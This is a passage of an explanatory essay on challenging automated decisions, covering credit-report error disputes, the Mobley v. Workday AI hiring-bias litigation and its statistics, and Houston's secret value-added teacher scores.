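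ProPublica connects the declines with the retreat of the CFPB, whose acting director ordered a stop to nearly all its work in February 2025. The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, many of them from credit repair firms that charge customers to challenge negative entries. That problem is real, but complaints about Equifax surged too, and the relief it gave mostly kept pace. Relief had also fallen earlier. The CFPB reported that, among complaints by people who had already disputed an error, the share that brought relief from the three bureaus fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. Such figures probably reflect how the bureaus treat complaints more than how many entries are wrong.

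Most disputes never reach the regulator. When the CFPB (2025) settled with Equifax, it found that the company alone handles about 765,000 a month, and the outcomes of disputes brought directly to the bureaus are not public. It is also uncertain how many people who complain to the CFPB have already disputed the problem with the bureau. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of those who complained of errors or poor investigations said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure roughly matched what consumers said. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reports that the CFPB has decided to stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, so outsiders may soon know less.

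### Why a valid dispute can fail

Bureaus and suppliers communicate about disputes mainly through a web platform called e-OSCAR. The bureau fills in a one-page form with the consumer's details, the disputed account and a three-digit code for the type of dispute. It can add a short description and attach documents. The supplier replies with a two-digit code to tell the bureau whether to keep, change or delete the entry, and the two usually exchange nothing else.

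In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian over its part in this exchange. The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes practices under which Dana would find no option for a settled debt on Experian's website and would be directed to "Account paid in full". Experian would then convert her choice into a code meaning only that she disputes the account's status, although e-OSCAR has a separate code for settled debts. Experian's policy is to attach relevant documents, but the CFPB alleges that Experian's staff sometimes fail to do so. An employee at the bank might then see only that Dana disputes the status of her account, look it up in the database that produced the error, and confirm that she still owes the money.

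The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted suppliers' answers even when they made no sense. Some showed an overdue amount larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the borrower had paid off the loan. Experian sometimes used preset rules to make such answers look consistent, without asking the supplier what was true. It routinely failed to check disputed bankruptcies against court records, which it could have done cheaply. Deleted debts also reappeared after a lender sold them to a debt buyer, because Experian's safeguards stopped only the original supplier from reporting them again. Experian sent some consumers letters saying it had "updated" an entry, with identical "before" and "after" versions.

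The volume of disputes explains part of this. Experian typically processes more than a million a month. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 to respond to disputes covering 38 million items. Checking every item by hand would have given them about half a minute for each. The company says it has since hired more workers.

Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. It argued in court that the CFPB had to show actual inaccuracies, and that regulators and courts had accepted its procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California mostly disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Michelle Williams Court found it well settled that a bureau cannot show a reasonable investigation by relying only on the e-OSCAR exchange. The decisions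 Experian cited concerned bureaus with no reason to doubt the data's supplier.

But she dismissed two claims of unfair practices because the CFPB had not alleged that poor coding or reliance on suppliers led to inaccurate reports. A careless investigation can still reach the right answer, so proof of carelessness alone does not show which entries are false.

The judge also dismissed some older claims as filed too late, but allowed them in October 2025 after the CFPB amended its complaint. Experian filed its answer in November. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides were still gathering evidence after a further ruling in January 2026. The court had not decided whether the allegations were true. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026) notes that the CFPB has continued this case while dropping six others on credit reporting.

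### Accurate records about the wrong person

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez after a TransUnion report warned that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The government's list may have been correct, but TransUnion was wrong to connect it with Ramirez. Asking a data supplier to confirm its own record will not catch this kind of error, because the record can be true of somebody else.

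When Ramirez requested his file, TransUnion sent a copy without the warning and disclosed the warning in a separate letter that did not explain how to dispute it. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar misleading warnings in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages in federal court for its careless matching. The Court found no concrete harm to the other 6,332 because TransUnion had not sent their reports to businesses.

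Someone who discovers an error early can therefore dispute it but may be unable to sue over it. Private plaintiffs must also show that the information was inaccurate. In the Experian case, the judge did not require the CFPB to show this because it enforces the law in the public interest, quoting *Ramirez* to contrast it with private plaintiffs. Challenging faulty procedures is thus left largely to regulators, and the main regulator has withdrawn from much of this work.

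Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant interviewed by ProPublica, had a similar identity problem. Her credit reports showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She then sent a certified letter with the loan manager's statement that she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

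### Accurate data that a person does not want used

Ploug and Holm's data dimension also includes the objection that some information is too sensitive to use even if it is correct. The American dispute procedure covers only "completeness or accuracy". If Dana's report correctly listed an unpaid hospital bill, she might argue that an illness is weak evidence of whether she will repay a car loan, but the bureau could verify the bill and keep it on her report.

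The CFPB reports that improper use of reports was the second most common issue in credit reporting complaints in 2025, and that some consumers objected on privacy grounds to the bureaus compiling their information at all. Some companies replied by explaining what the Act permits.

American law deals with unwanted data mainly through general rules. The Act bars most negative entries after seven years, and a 2018 amendment lets veterans remove medical debts for which the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable. Several states have banned medical debt from credit reports. The CFPB maintains that federal law overrides those bans, and the law firm Goodwin said in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) that it was watching for legal challenges to that position.

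Wrong data is sometimes hard to distinguish from unwanted data. Courts can treat a true statement as inaccurate if its presentation misleads. For example, a "hard inquiry", a note that a company has requested someone's file, can record a real request but still give a false impression if that person never applied for credit. The CFPB alleges that Experian refuses to investigate these entries unless the person claims something like fraud or identity theft.

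### What a challenge to data requires

Under the Act, Dana can fairly easily learn which bureau sent the report and which bank supplied the entry. Ramirez's case shows that she may also need to know how the bureau decided that a record was hers. Knowing the sources would have led Ramirez to an accurate government list, but it would not have explained why the bureau wrongly matched him to a name on it.

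She also needs the inputs from the day of the refusal. Her free report shows the file as it is when she asks for it, and a supplier may have changed an entry since the refusal. Even if the file is correct, the lender may have received wrong information. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement over a coding error that gave lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022. A borrower refused in those weeks could have checked every entry in her file without finding the cause. The lender should therefore keep the data and score it used.

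Somebody other than the supplier must be able to judge the evidence. A bureau cannot fully investigate each of a million disputes a month, and it may be reasonable to accept the supplier's confirmation when a consumer denies an entry without offering evidence. But once Dana produces a settlement letter, someone should read it and ask the bank to explain why its record differs. The Act already allows bureaus to reject frivolous disputes, so the abuse they complain of does not justify ignoring her letter.

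The largest gap comes after the correction. Colorado's 2026 law also includes a right to correct data, and the European credit scoring cases concern what a scorer must explain, but Dana already knows what went wrong and needs the lender to decide again. She must usually reapply, perhaps on worse terms, and the new application may add another hard inquiry to her report. The FTC's researchers had reports rescored to find out whether errors mattered. A lender could do the same for Dana by running her corrected report through the model it used when it refused her, and then reconsider the refusal. She might still not get the loan, but the false debt would no longer count against her.

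## Alleging bias in Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, has been rejected for jobs more than a hundred times. The employers all took applications through a platform made by Workday, a Californian company that sells personnel software. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Dana could prove her credit report wrong with a single letter, but none of Mobley's rejections proves by itself that anyone treated him unfairly.

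The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He says he met the requirements for the jobs, and that one of them, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Unum rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., when it is unlikely anyone was reading applications. Some employers required personality tests, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse.

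No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday denied them and said its customers keep full control of hiring.

### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these laws do not cover software vendors. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could sue the company as an agent, because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to its tools the task of rejecting applicants, which they traditionally do themselves. She saw no reason in the statutes to treat software differently from an outside firm whose staff read the applications.

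This reasoning does not make every vendor an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not liable, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, because they recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally, and if the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

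Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume that the allegations are true. She found that Mobley had a case to argue, but did not decide whether Workday's tools do what he says. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this result. His remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it to.

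### Why one rejection reveals so little

A person can often prove a data error by showing that a record doesn't match a fact about them. Bias is harder for a rejected applicant to prove because it shows up in a comparison between groups. The applicant sees only one outcome, which doesn't show bias by itself because a fair system rejects people too.

Suppose that an employer's software screens 200 applicants over forty and 200 younger ones. It advances 20 of the older applicants, or 10%, and 40 of the younger ones, or 20%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5. To check whether chance could explain the gap, assume that age makes no difference and that both groups share the overall rate of 60 in 400, or 15%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then

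√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.036

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 such comparisons. If each group had only 20 applicants, and 2 older and 4 younger people advanced, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

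A federal guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.5 is well below that, but the guideline covers race, sex and national origin, not age. A gap alone does not establish liability under any of these laws. The plaintiffs must also show that a specific practice caused the gap. The defendant can then try to justify the practice, for instance by showing that it selects for a skill the job requires.

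Even if the plaintiffs succeed, the comparison does not identify which applicants lost out. If the older applicants had advanced at the younger group's rate, 40 of them would have moved on instead of 20. So the software denied about 20 people an opportunity, but it rejected 180, and each of those rejected can only say that she might be one of the 20.

Mobley got past this difficulty at the start of the case because of his hundred rejections. Lin distinguished him from a man in an earlier case who had asked the court to infer a disparity from his own dismissal, "a single data point". She compared Mobley's record to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. That comparison may be reasonable for deciding whether a case can begin, but the rejections are weak statistical evidence because the applications all came from the same man, and any other weakness in his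 résumé would have counted against him each time.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged forty and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but not recommended them, and either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

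Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin answered that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over forty, is the same for every applicant. She also held that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice therefore don't have to show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter if they want damages. Huang and Grote treat evidence about a whole system separately from one person's challenge. Lin's approach connects the two by letting the court settle the general question first and individual damages afterwards.

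Two rulings in 2026 allowed the age claim to continue. In March, according to HR Dive (2026), Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. In June, she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday runs the tools from its California headquarters.

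*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that by September the plaintiffs had gone further, seeking class status for claims of discrimination based on age, sex, disability and race. Their motion relies on statistics and, according to Duane Morris lawyers in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, alleges a disparity of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

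If these figures are correct, chance is not a serious explanation, but they don't measure the size of the disadvantage. If software advanced 20% of a million men and 19% of a million women, the gap would also be about 18 standard errors, yet the women's selection rate would be 95% of the men's. Almost any difference is statistically significant in very large groups, so a court needs the selection rates as well.

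Workday replied on 10 November 2026 by opposing class status and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Workday also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

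One of Workday's arguments concerns causation. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the outcomes should differ if the software caused the harm. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so these declarations could hardly reveal a difference. A better test would compare the gap in advancement rates between older and younger applicants at employers that used a feature with the gap at employers that didn't. If older applicants advanced at half the younger rate in both groups, something other than the feature would probably be the cause.

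### The evidence a challenge needs

Ploug and Holm's three items on bias (training data, labelling and bias tests) all matter in hiring, labelling perhaps most. The radiologists who labelled scans for Eva's hospital were at least trying to identify cancer. In hiring software, the label is often a recruiter's past decision, so software trained on it learns which candidates recruiters preferred, and those may not be the candidates who would have done the job well. Mobley alleges something similar, that one Workday component detects which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday told the court that this component only connects employers to other companies' AI features.

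Workday has tested another feature, Candidate Skills Match, which grades how well an applicant's skills fit a job. The plaintiffs asked for the results, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Lin upheld the decision in June.

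Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for lawyers who defend employers, recommends the arrangement as a model. The firm warns that a company may lose the privilege if it uses favourable results to defend itself in court. Workday had not used its results this way, though it told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Companies have a fair interest in candid legal advice, but an applicant cannot check a vendor's public assurance if all the testing behind it is privileged.

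She would also need records of who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, the customers own it under their contracts. Some subpoenaed customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. Those reports can show whom Workday employs but not, on their own, whom the software turned away.

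Part of the delay was the plaintiffs' fault. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin found that their lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not subpoenaed any of them by January. For months they barely used the rules that let them request evidence. Hardly any rejected applicant could use these rules without a lawyer and a lawsuit.

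An explanation would not replace these records. Even if Workday had truthfully told Mobley that his skills were a "low" match for a job, the system could still give low scores too often to older people with the same skills.

### A pattern that one applicant could test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had a much easier case against iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. A woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and received an automatic rejection. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. According to HR Dive, she sent the second application about a day later, and it was otherwise identical.

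She had run a paired test, like changing "female" to "male" in Eva's data. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified people. The company denied this but settled in 2023 for $365,000, less than $1,900 a person. If it hires in the United States again, it must also invite the people it allegedly rejected because of age to interviews (EEOC, 2023), which is closer to reconsideration than anything Dana could demand from her lender.

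The test worked well because the alleged rule was crude. As Seyfarth points out, the EEOC's complaint described a cut-off by date of birth and did not mention machine learning. Mobley could not easily run the same test. If he changed his graduation year from 1995 to 2015, he would also have to delete his earliest jobs, so the two applications would differ in experience as well as apparent age. He would also see only the employer's answer, which might reflect a recruiter's judgement, and not the software's scores. An informative test would have to run on the scoring system itself, in the version and with the settings the employer used. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a survey of 168 legal cases, proposes a right to have such tests run without seeing inside the model.

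The EEOC is now less likely to bring a case like Mobley's. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. The iTutorGroup suit alleged a deliberate age limit, so the order would not rule out a similar suit. Unintended bias in complex software is harder to detect, and private plaintiffs now largely have to challenge it themselves.

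### Why deleting age does not remove it

Workday says that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify protected characteristics such as race, age or disability. This answers the allegation in iTutorGroup well, but it does not settle Mobley's. His résumé gives 1995 as his graduation year and names Morehouse College, a historically black college for men. Lin found it plausible that software could detect his age and race from these facts. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an address, schools and past employers allow good guesses about many other traits.

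Facts of this kind are called proxies, and software can rely on them without anyone intending it. Suppose recruiters used to advance 20% of younger applicants and 10% of equally qualified applicants over forty. A developer deletes age from the records but keeps the year of graduation. Of the applicants who graduated before 2005, 90% are over forty, compared with 10% of later graduates. The records show that recruiters advanced 11% of the earlier graduates (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%) and 19% of the later ones. A model fitted to these records will give the earlier graduates lower scores, although it never receives anyone's age.

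The developer could delete the graduation year too, but length of experience and the names of past employers would still carry some of the same information. Deleting everything connected with age would also remove facts that matter for the job. It is more useful to compare results by group and then find which inputs produce any gap.

Health is harder to infer. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the plaintiffs had not alleged how Workday's products could disadvantage her. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that software can detect gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment. In June Lin allowed the amended claim to proceed after finding that she had permitted these additions, but she has not found that the tools do any of this.

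### Two difficulties in testing for bias

An employer that never asks applicants their age cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages older people. The age claim against Workday has run into this problem. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. The iTutorGroup settlement bars the company from asking for birth dates before a job offer, which prevents another explicit age cut-off but also makes a hidden one harder to find.

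Employers can reduce the problem by asking for such details on a separate, voluntary form and keeping the answers away from recruiters and the screening software. Some people will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who don't. A tester can also estimate age from graduation year, which Lin suggested as a way of finding people to notify about the lawsuit. Errors in these estimates make the measured gap smaller than the true one. With the proportions in the example above, a true gap of ten percentage points between older and younger applicants would appear as eight. A gap in estimated data is therefore worth taking seriously, and a small one does not prove that the software is fair.

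The choice of measure causes a different problem. Suppose that a job requires experience with a particular program, and that 40 of 200 older applicants and 80 of 200 younger ones have that experience. The software makes some mistakes and produces these results.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Advanced | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
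| Qualified applicants who advanced | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Advanced applicants who were qualified | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Unqualified applicants who advanced | 10 of 160 (6%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of advancing in either group, and an employer can trust a recommendation equally for both. Yet older applicants advance at half the rate of younger ones, and an unqualified younger applicant is more than twice as likely to advance as an unqualified older one. Better programming would not make all these measures equal. To advance 60 people from each group, even perfect software would have to advance 20 unqualified older applicants and reject 20 qualified younger ones. And as long as the software makes some mistakes and the groups differ in how many are qualified, if the percentages are equal across groups in the two rows showing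 75%, the percentages in the last row must differ.

Testing is still useful, because different measures are relevant to different complaints. An applicant who says the software shuts out older people should look first at the rates of advancement, and Lin noted that disparate impact plaintiffs need not begin by proving they were qualified. The employer can respond with the figures for qualified applicants, but someone should then check how it decided who was qualified. If it relied on ratings from managers who undervalued older workers, the reassuring 75% would reflect their bias. A vendor should choose its measures before it sees the results and disclose the underlying counts, so it cannot report only the most flattering figure.

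### What the vendor and the employer must each keep

Workday and its customers each hold part of the evidence. A vendor knows how it built the software, so it should keep each released version, a description of the training data and how people labelled it, and its test results by group. It should test again whenever it changes the model substantially. It can seek confidential legal advice, but it should also run some tests that it is prepared to disclose. One reason is that California's rules make the presence or absence of such testing relevant evidence in a discrimination claim, according to the National Law Review.

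An employer knows how it used the software, so it should record which features it had switched on, what score each applicant received, what the recruiter saw and did, and who advanced. It must also compare outcomes among its own applicants, because a vendor's average across thousands of customers can hide a serious gap at one of them. The contract should state whether the employer or the vendor will produce the records in a dispute, so that neither can refer the applicant to the other.

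Applicants need to know that software scored them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* mentions experts who think few people have sued over such tools partly because many don't know that employers use them. If a test reveals bias, the employer should correct the system, score the affected applicants again and contact those who would now advance. Some of the jobs will no longer be open, but an interview for the next vacancy would still help them.

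## Checking teachers' performance scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District in Texas judged many of its teachers partly by a score that neither they nor the district could recalculate. SAS, an American software company, used test results to estimate how much each teacher had helped students progress, and the district treated a low score as a reason for dismissal. Nine teachers and their union sued. Their best argument was that teachers could not check whether their own scores had been calculated correctly. This was narrower than what Mobley has to show, which is how software treats thousands of applicants.

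### How test results become a rating

Value-added scoring predicts how a teacher's students will do on a test, usually from their earlier results, and attributes any difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. Suppose Ruth teaches fifth-grade maths. Students with similar records elsewhere in the state average 1,600 points, so the model predicts 1,600 for her class. Her class averages 1,580, so her value-added score is 1,580 − 1,600 = −20.

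Some of that difference is luck, since a few students may have been ill or guessed badly. Houston therefore divided each score by its standard error and called the result the Teacher Gain Index. If Ruth's standard error is 8, her index is −20/8 = −2.5. The district rated teachers below −2 "well below" expected growth, and those from −1 up to 1 as showing "no detectable difference". A colleague with the same −20 but only nine students would have a standard error of about 13 and an index of about −1.5, so the district would give her the milder rating of "below".

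The full calculation is longer. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024), which describes a later model for Texas, predicts a student's score *ŷ* as

*ŷ* = *m* + *b*₁(*x*₁ − *m*₁) + *b*₂(*x*₂ − *m*₂) + …

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the student's earlier scores, the *m* terms are averages, and the *b* terms are weights that the software estimates from other students' results. A second step adjusts for some characteristics of students and schools. A score of zero means a teacher's students progressed as much as the average teacher's, so about half of all teachers fall below zero every year, even if all of them teach well.

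### From a low score to a dismissal

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how Houston used these scores. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district added "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" to its reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly by progress towards that goal. The share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3% in the first year to 25% by the third.

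The district said it had dismissed nobody solely because of a low score, but Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found evidence to the contrary in the record. Some teachers had received letters saying that the school board accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for poor student progress "as reflected by value-added scores". The union's president named twelve members who had lost permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination proceedings, so none had a hearing on their scores.

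### What a teacher could check

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state may not take away a person's property without due process of law, and a public school teacher's contract counts as property while it is in force. Earlier rulings by the federal appeals court for the region require a school district to give the reason for a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Texas law also gives the teacher a hearing where she can cross-examine witnesses and present evidence.

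Houston gave its teachers a general description of the method and a guide to reading their reports. Each teacher also received a list of the students linked to her and the share of their teaching credited to her. At most, she could also see the test histories of students currently at her school. SAS kept its source code and other details of the method secret, even from the district, which never audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores.

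Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, was allowed to view the code on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer, under a strict confidentiality order. He still could not reproduce the scores, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, written by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley. Rothstein said the district had provided far too little information about the model.

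Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had learned how the laboratory worked and had been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case, because drug testing is an established procedure and experts still disagree about value-added scoring.

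The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. The vendor can keep its secrets, but a public employer that cannot give due process while using a secret algorithm must stop using it for such decisions. The district also argued that nobody needs to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. But it calculated scores to two decimals, and an index of −2.01 brought a worse rating than −1.99. Smith also did not believe that a hearing officer would freely disregard the number the district itself used to define ineffective teachers.

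In May 2017 Smith therefore refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and the two sides settled that October without a trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017).

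The case has limited reach because it concerned a public employer and teachers with a legal claim to their jobs. Smith cited a Tennessee ruling that teachers had no such claim to a performance bonus. Applicants to a private company, like Mobley, could not use this argument.

### Correcting one score can change others

Houston told its teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score on its own. If it changed one teacher's information, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's reports. Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". He reasoned that a teacher cannot confirm that her score is right without the data behind all the scores, because each score depends on the others.

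Suppose, as a simplified example, that the model compares 100 teachers with their own average, and the district recorded one class's result 20 points too low. Correcting the mistake raises the average by 20/100 = 0.2 points, so the teacher of that class gains 19.8 points and each of the other 99 loses 0.2. If one of those 99 has a standard error of 8, their index falls by 0.2/8 = 0.025. A drop of that size hardly matters to most teachers, but one at −1.98 falls to −2.005 and is now rated "well below".

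Smith was right that full verification needs everybody's data. But a mistake about Ruth's own students could change her score a great deal, while a single mistake in another class will usually have very little effect on it. She would therefore benefit from access to her own students' records, although they would not reveal a programming error that affected every class.

A right to individual correction works best when a record concerns only one person. Dana's credit bureau can delete a false debt without touching anyone else's file. Ruth can also demand that the district correct a student's test result, but her score compares her with other teachers, so correcting it properly may worsen the rating of a colleague who has had no chance to respond. The district should still correct the error, but carefully. It could first recalculate her score while holding the averages and weights fixed, which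 should cost much less than a full run. Before dismissing anyone, it could then rerun everything, raise any other ratings that had been too low, and leave unchanged those that would fall. The results would be slightly inconsistent, but nobody would lose a job because somebody else's score was corrected.

Houston's current appraisal system explicitly ranks teachers against each other. In its guidebook for 2025–26, the Houston Independent School District (2025) bases 35 of 100 points on student results and awards them according to a teacher's percentile among colleagues in the same group. The district aims to place 3% of teachers in the lowest band, so if Ruth leaves that band after a correction, someone else will probably enter it. Teachers can ask the district to review errors in their class lists. The appeal procedure covers classroom observations, ratings for planning and professionalism,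 and any "larger holistic concern", but doesn't mention scores for student results. According to Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system*, the district planned to start basing many salaries partly on these appraisals in 2026–27.

### A wrong sum, a noisy method or the wrong measure

Ruth could dispute her score of −2.5 on three grounds. The calculation may be wrong, because the district linked her to students she never taught or because the program has a bug. The calculation may be right but the method too noisy to judge a teacher by one class. Or the score may be precise but measure something other than good teaching. Smith's due process ruling covered only the first ground. He defined a score as accurate if it was calculated correctly from the right data by the vendor's own method, and he treated the method's validity as a separate question.

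#### Noise

Even with perfect arithmetic, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers would score below −2 by chance. That assumes the standard errors are right, but Rothstein concluded that SAS's model overstated its precision. If the true standard errors were one and a half times as large, about 91 would score below −2. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warns that standard errors are large even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable.

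The teachers raised this in a second claim, that the scores had no rational connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. Smith rejected it because the Constitution requires very little here and lets governments use "blunt tools". He again cited the Tennessee ruling on bonuses, in which the court had also accepted scores at a 68% confidence level, reasoning that a civil trial needs only 51%. That comparison is mistaken because a 68% confidence level describes how often the method's margin of error would include a teacher's true score, not the probability that a particular teacher is ineffective. That probability also depends on how many teachers are ineffective, just as the meaning of Eva's positive scan depended on how many people had cancer.

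#### The wrong measure

More data reduces noise but doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In Houston, teachers with many students still learning English were less likely to score well. Amrein-Beardsley points out that nobody could tell whether these teachers were less effective or the model was biased against them. Rothstein also found that in some grades and subjects, teachers whose students already had very high scores rarely earned high ratings, probably because the tests left those students little room to improve. Test scores also miss some of what teachers do, such as encouraging creativity or helping colleagues.

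The court rejected this complaint and the one about noise. Rothstein himself had agreed that there was fairly good evidence that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's effect on growth in test scores. That evidence was more than enough to show a rational connection.

Smith rejected two other claims. The teachers called the system too vague, but they knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score, and a rule can be clear even if it produces errors. They also alleged unequal treatment because principals had to adjust their classroom ratings to match the scores. Smith did not think this amounted to classifying teachers, and the district denied having such a policy. If principals did adjust their ratings, though, a teacher could no longer use a good classroom rating as independent evidence against a bad score.

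#### The case for the scores

The district pointed out that 42 states used some measure of student performance to evaluate teachers and that many academics endorsed value-added models. SAS argues in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that its models largely follow the statisticians' recommendations and have to be complex to meet teachers' own concerns about test data. The company adds that students' backgrounds have little to do with their progress once a model includes enough earlier scores. SAS's 2024 model for Texas nevertheless adjusts for whether a school is rural and for a student's "census tier", a measure of neighbourhood disadvantage.

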